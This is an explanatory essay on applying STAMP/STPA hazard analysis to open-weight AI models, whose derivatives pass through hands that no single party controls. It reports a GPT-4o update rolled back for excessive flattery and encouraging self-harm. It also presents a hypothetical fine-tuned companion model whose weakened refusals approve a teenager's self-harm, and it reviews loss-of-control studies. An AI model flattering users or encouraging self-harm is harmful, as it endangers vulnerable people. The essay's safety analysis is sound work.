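# Hazard analysis for AI ecosystems with no identifiable controller

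## Controllers, safety constraints and open-weight models

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could harm people before it does so. Aircraft makers, railways and chemical companies use it to decide which safeguards a design needs. Its methods generally rely on the assumption that a known group of people runs the system and can carry out the analysts' recommendations. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, fit that assumption badly. After a developer publishes the weights, other people alter the model, repackage it, upload it elsewhere and build products on it, often without any contact with the developer or one another. Analysts must therefore ask separately whether they can find a hazard and whether anyone can act on the finding, which an aircraft maker can treat as a single question.

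### From broken parts to inadequate control

Traditional hazard analysis treats an accident as a chain of events that starts when something breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts under pressure and throws out fragments. The analyst estimates how likely each failure is, then looks for places to break the chain with a stronger wall, a spare component or a barrier. Leveson and Thomas accept that this approach suited the electromechanical machines of the past, but argue that it suits software-heavy systems less well because interactions between parts can cause harm even when every part meets its requirements.

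The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a Lufthansa flight that landed at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board, in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Thrust reversers endanger an aircraft if they open in flight, so the A320's logic kept them locked until the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help to slow the aircraft, needed either the same signal or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They banked to counter the crosswind, and the right gear touched down first. The left gear followed nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers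 and reversers began to work only then, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

The commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, and the braking logic did what its designers had specified. However, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, with the braking design and gaps in the aircraft manual as contributing factors. Three main tyres also had worn treads, and the tower's wind data arrived late. None of these problems was a component failure, and a more reliable version of the same logic would also have held the reversers shut.

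Leveson (2011) explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers can establish a valve's reliability by examining it alone, but its safety depends on the plant around it. The same is true of model weights, which may do no harm in a spelling checker but a good deal of harm in a program that acts as a teenager's confidant.

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) presents a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic concept is the constraint, rather than the event as in older theories. An analyst starts from a loss, which is an outcome that those affected regard as unacceptable, such as death or injury. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for the system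 to avoid the hazard. For example, the aircraft must slow down in time after landing. In STAMP, accidents happen because the system's controls did not enforce such constraints, and broken parts are one possible reason.

Leveson uses an accident at an English chemical plant to show how a constraint on a whole system becomes a constraint on one part. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reactor. Its programmers had followed an instruction to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged whenever a fault occurred. The computer received a signal of low oil in a gearbox after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. It froze the settings, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. The missing constraint on the plant was that water must be flowing whenever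 catalyst is, which for the software meant opening the water valve before the catalyst valve. STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, is a procedure for finding such constraints before an accident.

### The control loop

A controller is a person, organisation or machine that can act on a process to enforce a safety constraint. The A320's braking logic was a controller whose goal was to keep the reversers shut in the air and free them on the ground. Its control actions were to lock and unlock them, the process was the landing aircraft, and its feedback came from switches on the shock absorbers. A controller interprets feedback and chooses actions using a process model, which is its representation of the current state of what it controls. In a person this is a mental picture. In a machine it may be just a stored value, and at Warsaw that value amounted to "not landed" for nine seconds while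 the aircraft ran along the runway.

Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby four conditions that anyone or anything must meet in order to control a process:

- It must have a goal, such as keeping a temperature below a limit.
- It must be able to affect the state of the process.
- It must have, or be, a model of the process.
- It must be able to find out what state the process is in.

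The pilots at Warsaw were also controllers, but they did not fully meet the conditions for control. They had the goal. They had lost one control action, braking, though the commission judged that they could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. Their process model was wrong because the bounce of the right gear gave them the impression that both gears were down. Given that belief, braking was the natural thing to try. Some of their feedback was out of date, since the tower gave them a wind reading that no longer held, but the cockpit display correctly showed a tailwind above the permitted 10 knots, and they did not react to it.

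Leveson argues that accidents in which no part broke most often come from a mismatch between the controller's model of the process and the process itself. Delay can produce the same result even when every condition holds, because instructions take time to have an effect and measurements take time to come back.

Ashby's list can also be used to test whether someone who claims to be in control, or is assumed to be, actually is. A company may want its published model never to harm a child. But if it cannot see who is running the model or alter their copies, it is not a controller, even though it has a goal and some knowledge of the process.

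### From legislature to operator

The pilots and the braking logic were the lowest controllers in a hierarchy. Leveson describes the usual form of this hierarchy in a regulated industry. A legislature passes laws and funds regulators, who issue standards and certificates. Courts, insurers, industry associations and unions also apply pressure. Company management turns these demands into policy and budgets, and lower-level managers turn policy into working procedures. Operators, human or automated, then act on the physical process. Each level limits what the level below it may do, and information about the results travels back up through logs, audits, incident reports, public hearings and, at worst, accidents. Engineers call a diagram of this hierarchy a control structure. Leveson draws one for a system's development and another for its operation, with channels between them so that a manufacturer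 can tell operators what it assumed and operators can report how the product behaves.

Before the Warsaw accident, communication between Airbus and Lufthansa had not kept their manuals consistent. Airbus's manual allowed crews to add 15 knots to their approach speed in windshear, while Lufthansa's allowed 20. The landing-distance tables did not explain how to calculate the longer distance that the extra speed would require. After the accident, the commission addressed each of its recommendations to a party with the authority to carry it out. It asked for corrections to the operating manual, a study by Airbus of an emergency override for the braking lock, and better weather reporting by the Polish authorities.

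Leveson and Thomas explain that the vertical direction in a control structure represents authority. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, and pilots must generally comply. A pilot who declares an emergency also makes air traffic control respond, but this is feedback, because the pilot has no authority over the airspace. Influencing someone's actions is therefore not enough to count as control. Analysts also have to allow for disobedience, since pilots may refuse an instruction in order to keep a flight safe.

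The top of the structure need not be a government. Leveson requires only that responsibility for safety be distributed appropriately, and she would rather companies took it on than regulators stepped in. AI models could therefore have controllers even if no regulator oversaw them.

### Who does what with an open-weight model

When an open-weight model causes harm, there is seldom a list of addressees like the one at Warsaw. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, trace this difficulty to people's ability to use and adapt the models without centralised control, which also makes the models useful because it opens up research and spreads power beyond a few companies. A closed model may also have many contributors, but they tend to work in a coordinated way, and users generally reach the model through an interface that its provider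 runs. Open-weight models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often in several jurisdictions.

The main roles are these, and one party may fill several of them.

| Role | What the party does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a base model and publishes its weights | Weights, documentation, licence terms |
| Fine-tuner | Trains the weights further on chosen examples | Altered weights, sometimes with notes on the examples |
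| Merger | Combines the weights of two or more models | A new model with several parents |
| Converter | Repackages models into compressed formats that run on ordinary hardware | Smaller files, often in several versions |
| Model registry | Hosts files and serves downloads | Files, descriptions, download counts |
| Application maker | Builds a product around a model, with its own instructions and filters | A service |
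| User | Uses the product, or runs the model directly | Messages, complaints, reviews |

A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar modification. A lineage is the chain of derivatives from a base model, and a hop is one step in that chain. Model files are easy to pass down a lineage, but the people who receive them have to report very little back. A fine-tuner need not tell the developer what the new training changed, and someone who copies a file need not tell anyone.

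A hypothetical example shows how the roles connect. A developer publishes a general-purpose chat model. A fine-tuner trains it on affectionate dialogue to make it warmer, and a converter compresses the result so that it runs on cheap hardware. A model registry hosts the files. The maker of a companion app downloads the compressed version and uses it to sell conversations with an artificial friend. One customer is a teenager who has begun to write about self-harm. As at Warsaw, there may be no faulty part. The fine-tuner and the converter each produced what they intended, a warmer model and a smaller file.

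This chain shows how models descend from one another and should not be read as a control structure with the developer at the top. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control actions and feedback from other information that passes between parties. A weights file belongs to this last category. It shapes what the fine-tuner can make but gives the developer no power over the fine-tuner. Licence terms are closer to an instruction, though their effect depends on whether anyone can enforce them.

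Even the system boundary is hard to draw. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to include the parts over which the designers have some control. For a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is inside the boundary and the wind is outside it. Following this advice gives each party in the example chain a different system. The developer's system excludes everything after the download, while the app maker's excludes the original training. Control is diffuse when several parties each control a part and none can enforce a constraint on the whole.

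### Three meanings of "no identifiable controller"

People who say that nobody controls an AI model may mean that nobody has the authority to enforce a safety constraint on it, that several parties each have some of that authority but none has enough alone, or that someone has it but outsiders cannot tell who.

Recalling a published open-weight model is a clear example of missing authority. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody could do the same for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month from the registry Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing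 the copies they already have.

Leveson and Thomas allow that a process may have "zero or more controllers", but they advise analysts to treat a physical process without one as a probable mistake in the diagram. Engineers can add the missing controller while the system is still being designed. Adding one is harder once copies of an open-weight model are on private computers. A legislature could create a recall authority with a goal and a legal mandate, but it would have no dependable way to find or reach the copies. Control therefore has to be applied before release or close to the people at risk.

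Split authority contributed to the deaths of 26 people over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather. In Leveson's account, an Army base controlled the helicopters' flights and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. Neither base could ensure on its own that fighters and helicopters would recognise each other, and their common command was far above both in the chain of command. Investigators identified 130 factors in the shootdown. The military court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted.

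The remedy is coordination, through shared information, agreed handovers or a decision by a common superior. Leveson describes a steel plant where a signal between the furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each waited for the other to repair it. She also cites a suggestion that such problems increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager. The fine-tuner, the converter and the app maker in the example chain have no common manager at any level.

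A hidden controller is a different problem. Suppose that the teenager's parents want the companion app stopped. Its maker runs the model on its own servers and could switch it off within the hour. But the app store shows only a trade name, the company is registered abroad, and it does not disclose which model the app uses, so the parents cannot find out who has the authority to stop it. Casper and colleagues observe that complex supply chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. Because the maker can already stop the app, the parents need information rather than a new power over it. A duty to name the operator, a public register of such apps, or a technical means of tracing an output to a model would help.

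Which of these situations applies depends on the wording of the constraint. "This app must not encourage a user to self-harm" has a controller, the app maker, whether or not anyone can find it. "No app built on this derivative may do so" needs action from everyone who has built on the file. "No copy of the model may ever do so" has no controller once the weights are public. A remedy that suits one situation may do little for the others. A law requiring apps to name their operators would help the teenager's parents, but it would neither make separate app makers adopt the same safeguard nor retrieve copies of the weights.

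## A standard hazard analysis (STPA) applied to an open-weight ecosystem

Safety engineers apply Leveson's theory of accidents to a particular system through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The procedure has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas set out in a handbook:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts draw a boundary around the system and list the losses, the hazards and the safety constraints.
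2. Model the control structure. They record who controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. They work out how each action could lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. They explain why a controller might act in that way, or why a correct action might have no effect.

Engineers then turn the scenarios into design requirements, tests and operating procedures. Because STPA is a worst-case method, analysts record a dangerous action even if a safeguard would normally catch it, and they do not estimate how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA and so are not neutral judges of it, report that in comparisons it found every accident scenario that older techniques found and many more, often involving software.

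The example chain analyzed here is invented. The developer's chat model refuses to encourage self-harm. The fine-tuner, a hobbyist, trains the model on affectionate dialogue that contains nothing harmful, but the resulting companion model has weaker refusals, an effect researchers have seen in experiments with harmless data. The teenager's app runs on a compressed copy of the companion model. Months after the original release, the developer publishes a corrected version whose refusals stand up better to fine-tuning, but nobody further down the chain adopts it.

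### Losses, hazards and constraints

In an engineering project, management, regulators or customers usually choose which losses to analyse. The teenager and the teenager's parents belong to no such project, so the analyst has to choose on their behalf. The illustration uses two losses:

- L1: a user dies or suffers physical injury.
- L2: a user suffers lasting psychological harm.

Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to meet two criteria besides leading to a loss in a worst-case environment. It must be a state of the whole system rather than of one component, which rules out "the model's refusals are weak". It must also be a state the system never needs to enter. This rules out "aircraft in flight", because aircraft have to fly, and "a lonely person is talking to the app", because the app exists for such conversations. Each of the following hazards could lead to both losses.

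| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H1: An app encourages a user in crisis to self-harm, or explains how | No app may encourage a user in crisis to self-harm, or explain how |
| H2: An app continues a conversation with a user in crisis without directing them to human help | An app must recognise a user in crisis and direct them to human help |
| H3: An app runs on a model with a known dangerous defect although a correction exists | Once a correction exists, every app that runs the defective model or a derivative of it must adopt the correction, or an equivalent, within a set time |

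Analysts can usually write a constraint by inverting the hazard. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that limit the damage once something has gone wrong, and the constraint on corrections partly does this. They advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint this early, because analysts may then miss better ones. The constraint on human help therefore doesn't specify whether the app recognises a crisis through software, trained staff or both.

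### The control structure

In a new design, engineers assign each controller responsibilities that together would enforce the constraints. They then work out what information each controller needs to meet its responsibilities and what feedback would provide it. For example, an automatic brake that has to act after landing needs a signal that the aircraft is on the ground.

Nobody designed the example chain as a whole, so the analyst can only record what each party can currently do and find out.

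| Party | Control actions | Feedback it receives | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release, correct or stop distributing its own model; set licence terms | Its own tests, download counts, public comments | Which apps use derivatives, and how those derivatives behave |
| Fine-tuner | Choose training examples; publish, revise or withdraw the companion model | Its own trials, reviews, download counts | Whether the refusals survived the training |
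| Converter | Compress, publish, replace or withdraw files | Whether the files run | Changes in the model's behaviour; corrections to its ancestors |
| Registry | List, label or remove files | Uploads, downloads, complaints | What happens to files after download |
| App maker | Choose a model; write instructions and filters; direct users to help; suspend the service | Conversations, complaints, subscriptions | How earlier parties altered the model; whether a correction exists |

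A diagram would show these as five small control loops side by side. Because the weights file is neither a command nor feedback, horizontal arrows would show it passing from one loop to the next. Only the app maker's loop includes the teenager.

An analyst could add the teenager as a sixth controller, since the teenager can close the app, but a constraint offers little protection if a person in crisis has to enforce it.

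### Unsafe control actions

A control action is rarely dangerous in all circumstances. An aircraft's automatic brakes, for example, should engage after landing but not during take-off. Analysts therefore record the controller, the action, the hazard and the circumstances that make the action dangerous. They consider four types of error. A controller may fail to take a necessary action, take an action that causes a hazard, take an action at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

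Leveson and Thomas describe these four types as provably complete, meaning that every dangerous action fits one of them. Analysts can still miss an action or a controller. In the example chain, actions that could lead to a hazard include the following.

| Controller | Type of error | Action and circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Taken | Releases weights when ordinary fine-tuning can remove their refusals | H1 |
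| Developer | Too late | Publishes a correction after apps have already adopted derivatives | H3 |
| Fine-tuner | Taken | Publishes the companion model when training has weakened its refusals | H1 |
| Converter | Stopped too soon | Stops updating the compressed files while apps still depend on them | H3 |
| Registry | Not taken | Does not label or remove the companion model after receiving evidence of the defect | H1, H3 |
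| App maker | Taken | Offers the companion model to the public when it encourages self-harm in long conversations | H1 |
| App maker | Not taken | Does not direct a user to human help when the user writes about self-harm | H2 |
| App maker | Not taken | Does not replace the companion model when a correction exists | H3 |

Inverting each entry gives a constraint on one controller. The app maker, for instance, must direct users who write about self-harm to human help. It could meet all three of its constraints without anyone's permission, if necessary by switching to another model. The converter, however, cannot publish a corrected companion model until somebody has made one.

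### Two loss scenarios

Some loss scenarios explain why a controller takes an unsafe action, such as the app maker in the example chain offering the public a model that encourages self-harm.

The developer tests its model before release and reports that the model refuses to encourage self-harm. The hobbyist trains the model on affectionate exchanges, checks that it has become warmer, and publishes it. None of the exchanges mentions self-harm, so the hobbyist assumes the refusals are intact and does not repeat the developer's tests. The converter compresses the file, confirms that it runs, and copies the hobbyist's description, which names the developer's model as the source. The app maker reads the description, looks up the developer's test results, and assumes they apply to the compressed file. It tests the model only in cheerful conversations. Because it expects the model to refuse dangerous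 requests, it does not build a separate check for users in crisis. Some weeks later, the teenager writes about self-harm. The model has learned to agree with users, so it responds with approval. The app does not direct the teenager to anyone who could help, and the teenager comes to harm.

The hobbyist and the app maker both wrongly believe that test results for the original weights also apply to the altered ones. Leveson and Thomas list several sources of false beliefs, including incorrect feedback, correct feedback that a controller ignores, and missing feedback. Here the feedback was missing because nobody tested the altered model for refusals. The scenario leads to two requirements. Fine-tuners should repeat refusal tests after training, and app makers should test the exact file they intend to run. The app maker can adopt the second requirement at once. Nobody in the chain can order the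 hobbyist to adopt the first, although the registry could require refusal tests before listing a model.

Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to consider why a correct action might have no effect. In the example chain, the developer publishes a correction, but the teenager's app doesn't change.

The developer learns that ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's refusals, and it publishes a more resistant version. Downloads of the new version soon overtake those of the old one, so the developer concludes that the problem is shrinking. However, download counts do not show which copies are still running. Because the companion model has altered weights, updating it would require the hobbyist to repeat the training on the new version and the converter to compress the result. But the hobbyist has lost interest in the project, and the converter only works on files that others publish. The app maker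 runs a private copy that never contacts the registry, and nobody tells it that a correction exists, so the teenager continues to use the old companion model through the app.

When a command has no effect on an aircraft, engineers look for a break between the controller and the process. In one of the handbook's examples, a wiring error keeps a brake command from reaching the brakes. The developer's correction never had such a path. For it to reach the teenager, someone would have to notify the hobbyist and the app maker, the hobbyist would have to retrain the model, the converter would have to compress it again, and the app maker would have to install it. If any of them did nothing, the app would keep the defect unless its maker switched to a different model.

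### Where the analysis gets stuck

An analyst can produce all of these results even if no one is in charge of the chain. The analyst then has difficulty deciding whose system this is, keeping the analysis up to date and finding someone to carry out the recommendations.

If the developer's safety team drew its boundary around what the developer can partly control, it might never list an unadopted correction as a hazard. The illustration includes it because its boundary encloses the whole chain. Leveson and Thomas permit such a boundary, since they regard a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses. But they recommend a narrower one because the analysis is meant to remove or reduce hazards, which requires some control over them. With a wide boundary, the analyst is likely to find hazards that nobody can remove.

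In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) also regard predefined boundaries as a limitation of hazard analysis. They applied a modified form of STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to generate ideas. Their list of 20 stakeholders included local businesses and organisations that manage trails. From these they derived 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One hazard was that the assistant might send people into ecologically sensitive areas. The existing application had few controllers to analyse, so they used the second step of STPA to invent some, such as a monitoring dashboard and a way for users to withdraw consent to data collection. This worked because an application's developers can build these controllers themselves. An analyst could also sketch a service that notifies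 every app maker of a defect in a model's ancestor, but no single party in the example chain could make the others use it.

The constraint on corrections is hard to enforce because the example chain has no system engineers with the authority to assign the necessary tasks. On an aircraft project, system engineers would divide the constraint into tasks that together enforce it. Here, the developer would announce the correction, the registry would flag the affected files, the fine-tuner would retrain, the converter would compress the new model and the app maker would install it. An extension called STPA-Coordination deals with gaps between controllers who have to work together, but it does not supply the missing authority.

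STPA is good at exposing missing feedback. Suppose the developer is responsible for publishing corrections whenever derivatives become dangerous. To do this, it needs to know which derivatives are in use and how they behave, but the control structure has no channel for this information. The app maker has the most relevant evidence in its users' conversations. However, those conversations are private, and the app maker may gain nothing from reporting problems to a developer it has no contract with.

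Other parties may also join after the analysts have finished. Harel (2026), writing about complex systems whose control is spread among people and machines, argues that STPA assumes analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios and constraints during design. But someone might later merge the companion model with another model, and a second firm might use the result in an app for schools. Analysts can revise an STPA at any time, but they first have to learn that these newcomers exist. Writing entries for roles instead of named parties helps, because an entry about fine-tuners also applies to those who arrive later. Even so, the merged model has several parents, and correcting one may not help unless the others are changed too.

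Deliberate misuse causes a different problem. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask how an adversary could tamper with the commands, feedback or decision rules in each scenario. This suits an intruder who interferes with someone else's control loop. But a person who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals has full control of a private copy, understands what the training will do, and gets the intended result, all without interfering with anyone else's loop. STPA can still identify the hazard, but the constraint on this controller would forbid what the person set out to do. Useful recommendations therefore have to go to someone else, such as the registry that lists the file or the app makers who might choose it.

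### Where published studies draw the boundary

Researchers applying STPA to AI have mostly studied systems with a clear owner. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) comes closest to an exception. It analyses a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature infants, an automated insulin system for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each case, the paper draws three boundaries around stages of the work, such as collecting data, developing the model and using it, producing nine control diagrams in total. Some diagrams may cross organisational lines, since the one for the sepsis data includes a hospital's database manager as well as the teams that collect and process the data. However, the people inside each boundary were working on the same product or using it. The paper mentions the split between open-source and proprietary development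 as a reason harms are hard to identify, but its diagrams do not follow a model through successive changes by independent parties.

Two observations by Rismani and colleagues still apply to the example chain. The first is that teams often develop models with datasets that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups. The hobbyist and the app maker have the same problem with weights. The second is that the sepsis alarm's place in the control hierarchy depends on the hospital's rules. The alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, and a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it. By this reasoning, the developer's correction would become a control action only if app makers had to adopt it.

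Leveson and Thomas consider mistakes about who controls whom fairly harmless. An analyst who records a control action as feedback will still ask, at a later step, what happens if it arrives late or not at all. This is reassuring for finding hazards but much less so for acting on them, because an app maker can ignore information but not a binding order.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the language of control and feedback is poorly suited to joint decisions and social influence. Much of the example chain depends on such influence. The hobbyist's good reputation may persuade the app maker to choose the companion model, although the hobbyist has no authority over the app maker.

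The other studies are limited to a single organisation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) defines the system as one AI company and lists only that company's losses, but notes that a broader analysis could include regulators and computing providers.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to classify the ways people could lose control of AI systems. They model one simple arrangement, in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI system, and illustrate it with a national intelligence agency. They say they have not yet fully addressed systems with no single controller. They also leave out regulators, interactions between separate systems, and malicious people, all of which would matter in an open-weight ecosystem.

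Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a generic AI developer that uses AI agents to write its own software. They drew the system boundary around the developer's organisation and defined losses as outcomes its stakeholders would find unacceptable. They accept that this appears to understate the stakes for society, but argue that mixing the organisational and societal levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. Using STPA, they found, among other things, that slow decisions within an organisation can make a correct intervention come too late. They also used FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a hazard.

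Their argument for a narrow boundary is strong if a company will carry out the recommendations. But people outside the company then appear only as a source of liability, or not at all. In the example chain, such an analysis would give the developer a manageable list of tasks but leave the teenager outside the system. None of these studies offers a tested way to include everyone whose actions matter and still specify who should act.

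### Control actions with no named executor

Carlucci and colleagues also applied a related method called STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis). Analysts use it on a document that describes how an organisation intends to run a system, who will control it and what feedback they will receive. AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from the published safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from other company reports and legislation.

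They arranged the contents in a control structure with 21 rows, then checked whether each control loop was complete, whether the safety responsibilities were adequate, and whether the controllers coordinated with one another. Where the documents did not mention something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

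The check of the documents produced about 50 gaps. Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a system
- reporting incidents.

Legislation already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might expect that they can check who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues also found that someone had authority to widen a system's deployment, but nobody had matching authority to narrow it.

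These results concern published documents, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned all of these tasks internally without disclosing it. The compiled document also describes a generic developer, so a gap in it does not prove that any one company has the same gap. The number 50 also depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help read the documents and checked its output by hand, and they expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently.

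None of these studies offers a comparable analysis of an open-weight lineage, but the method would not be hard to transfer because it requires only documents, not access to anyone's internal operations. For the example chain, an analyst could search the developer's documentation, the licence, the registry's rules and the app's terms of service for the person who must withdraw a defective derivative from use, but these documents would probably name no one.

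The gap would differ from the ones that Carlucci and colleagues found. If a company's framework does not specify who can pause a system, the company may be able to fill the gap by publishing a job title. No party in the example chain could do so, because the job does not exist. STECA cannot show whether a missing controller is undisclosed or was never created, so an analyst who finds a missing name in an open-weight ecosystem still has to find out which.

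### The objection that STAMP presupposes a controller

STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. This seems to presuppose an enforcer, which might suggest that the theory does not apply to an ecosystem without one.

Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly enough to answer this objection. In their account, engineers can control hazards through barriers, interlocks and fail-safe design, and societies can control behaviour through regulation, culture, insurance, the courts and people's own self-interest. A thread on the maritime forum gCaptain, *Nancy Leveson Hazard Analysis*, reproduces an example in which road design controls how cars and trucks move and interact. On this view, a constraint can hold without anyone supervising each vehicle. Whether this answer works for open-weight models depends on how well design, markets and social norms would constrain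 behaviour in the example chain.

Design is the most promising of these. A kerb works without supervision because drivers cannot easily move it, and developers train refusals into a model so that they will also work without supervision. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and the hobbyist weakened the refusals without trying to. A constraint in the weights therefore works only to the extent that it resists later training. The developer who trained it into the model was also its controller at one time.

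Market pressure could come from insurers, for example, or from competition for customers. An insurer might refuse to cover the companion app unless its maker tested the model in conversations about self-harm. The insurer would have a goal, a means of affecting the app maker's behaviour and a reason to ask for evidence. It would nearly meet Ashby's conditions for control, but only over firms that want insurance. Competition for customers has no safety goal. If users prefer the companion that agrees with them most, competition will reward the trait that endangered the teenager.

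Norms among hobbyists could reduce the number of weakened models. If fine-tuners expected one another to repeat refusal tests before publishing, many would probably do it. The norm would least affect newcomers who had never heard of it and people who wanted the refusals gone. A single careless upload could also supply many apps.

The broad interpretation also has a drawback. If everything that shapes behaviour counts as control, every system has many controllers, and blaming an accident on inadequate control explains very little. Leveson and Thomas use a narrower sense of control when they explain how to draw a control structure. It involves the kind of authority that air traffic controllers have over pilots, purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, and typically some supervision. They also state that analysts need at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process before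 they can look for unsafe control actions.

The objection therefore does little to weaken STAMP as an explanation of accidents, since "nobody was able to enforce this constraint" can be a good explanation. It is a stronger objection to STPA as a source of recommendations, because somebody has to carry them out. Barrett and colleagues consider a similar worry about AI systems that may be too advanced for anyone to control. They suggest that modelling such a system could still be valuable if it showed the designers that the system was uncontrollable and they should not build it. For an open-weight model, such a finding is most useful before release, while the developer can still strengthen the refusals or withhold the weights.

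## Analysing several controllers when nobody is above them

Engineers have long built large systems from parts that other people own and run, and some have adapted STPA to these "systems of systems". Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, reserves the term for systems in which each component can do useful work separately (operational independence) and its owners continue to run it at least partly for their own purposes (managerial independence). Size and distance are irrelevant. An air defence network whose radars and missile batteries have separate commands qualifies even if it all fits on one ship, but a single missile does not, however complicated it is.

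### Which class an open-weight ecosystem belongs to

Maier distinguishes three classes by who manages the whole. US defence engineers later added a fourth, "acknowledged", between "directed" and "collaborative".

| Class | Management of the whole | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs it for set purposes, and the components normally comply | Most integrated air defence networks |
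| Acknowledged | A designated manager has objectives and a budget, but the components keep their own owners and aims, so changes need agreement | Missile defence assembled from several services' existing systems |
| Collaborative | The members agree on purposes, and a central body cannot compel them | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, national economies |

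Open-weight ecosystems are closest to the virtual class. The developer, hobbyist, converter and app maker in the example chain pass both of Maier's tests. No organisation represents them all, and they have no common aim, since the hobbyist wants a warmer model and the app maker wants subscribers.

Maier warns that people who treat a collaborative system as directed rely on cooperation that may not happen, and that people who treat a virtual system as collaborative may be surprised when others use it for new purposes. A developer who publishes a correction and expects everyone who maintains a derivative to apply it makes the same kind of classification mistake.

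The Internet is an imperfect comparison, however. A network that leaves it can still work by itself but loses access to everyone else, which gives the other members some power over it. The Internet's standards body cannot enforce its standards, but the main network operators can refuse to carry traffic from those who break them. A downloaded model works just as well without a connection, so the threat of exclusion is much weaker.

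Some parts of the ecosystem belong to other classes. A registry has authority over what it lists. A company that fine-tunes, compresses and deploys a model entirely in-house runs an ordinary system, because its components have no managerial independence. The class therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

*Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, a post on the software engineer Ian Sommerville's website, proposes sorting these systems by how their members make decisions. In the loosest class, the coalition, members have no formal governance but cooperate informally to keep the whole working. For example, the managers of a data feed would not change its format without notice. Converters and the people who write software for running compressed models have a similar reason to cooperate, because a file that won't load is useless to both. But a file with weakened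 refusals still loads, so this cooperation can keep the formats compatible without protecting the teenager.

### A method built around a coordinator

Axelsson and Kobetski, in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, adapt STAMP and its document-based offshoot STECA to systems of systems. Their analysts start from a description of how the whole will operate and take three steps:

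1. They list losses, hazards and constraints, leaving out any loss that a component could cause just as well by itself.
2. They model the control structure with help from the components' owners, who may be the only people with the necessary technical knowledge.
3. They look for inadequate control actions and their causes.

The output is a list of requirements for each component or for a coordinator. The losses may include a failed mission, leaked information or financial damage as well as injury.

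Axelsson and Kobetski tried the method on truck platooning, in which a person drives the lead truck and other trucks follow automatically at short distances to save fuel. If a faulty distance reading makes a follower accelerate, the gap may become too small. Each truck must check its sensor against a second source and return to manual control if the two disagree. If a heavy follower cannot keep up, the gap may become too large and the fuel saving is lost. To prevent this, the trucks with the weakest acceleration can go in front, or the follower can report the problem so that the lead truck slows down.

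This works because the trucks save fuel only by cooperating and somebody has organised the cooperation. Axelsson and Kobetski's general model places a coordinator above the components and includes an organisation that owns the whole system. In platooning, the coordinator helps trucks find one another and restricts platooning when road conditions are poor. One organisation operates the coordinator, and another sets the standards that let different makes of truck drive together.

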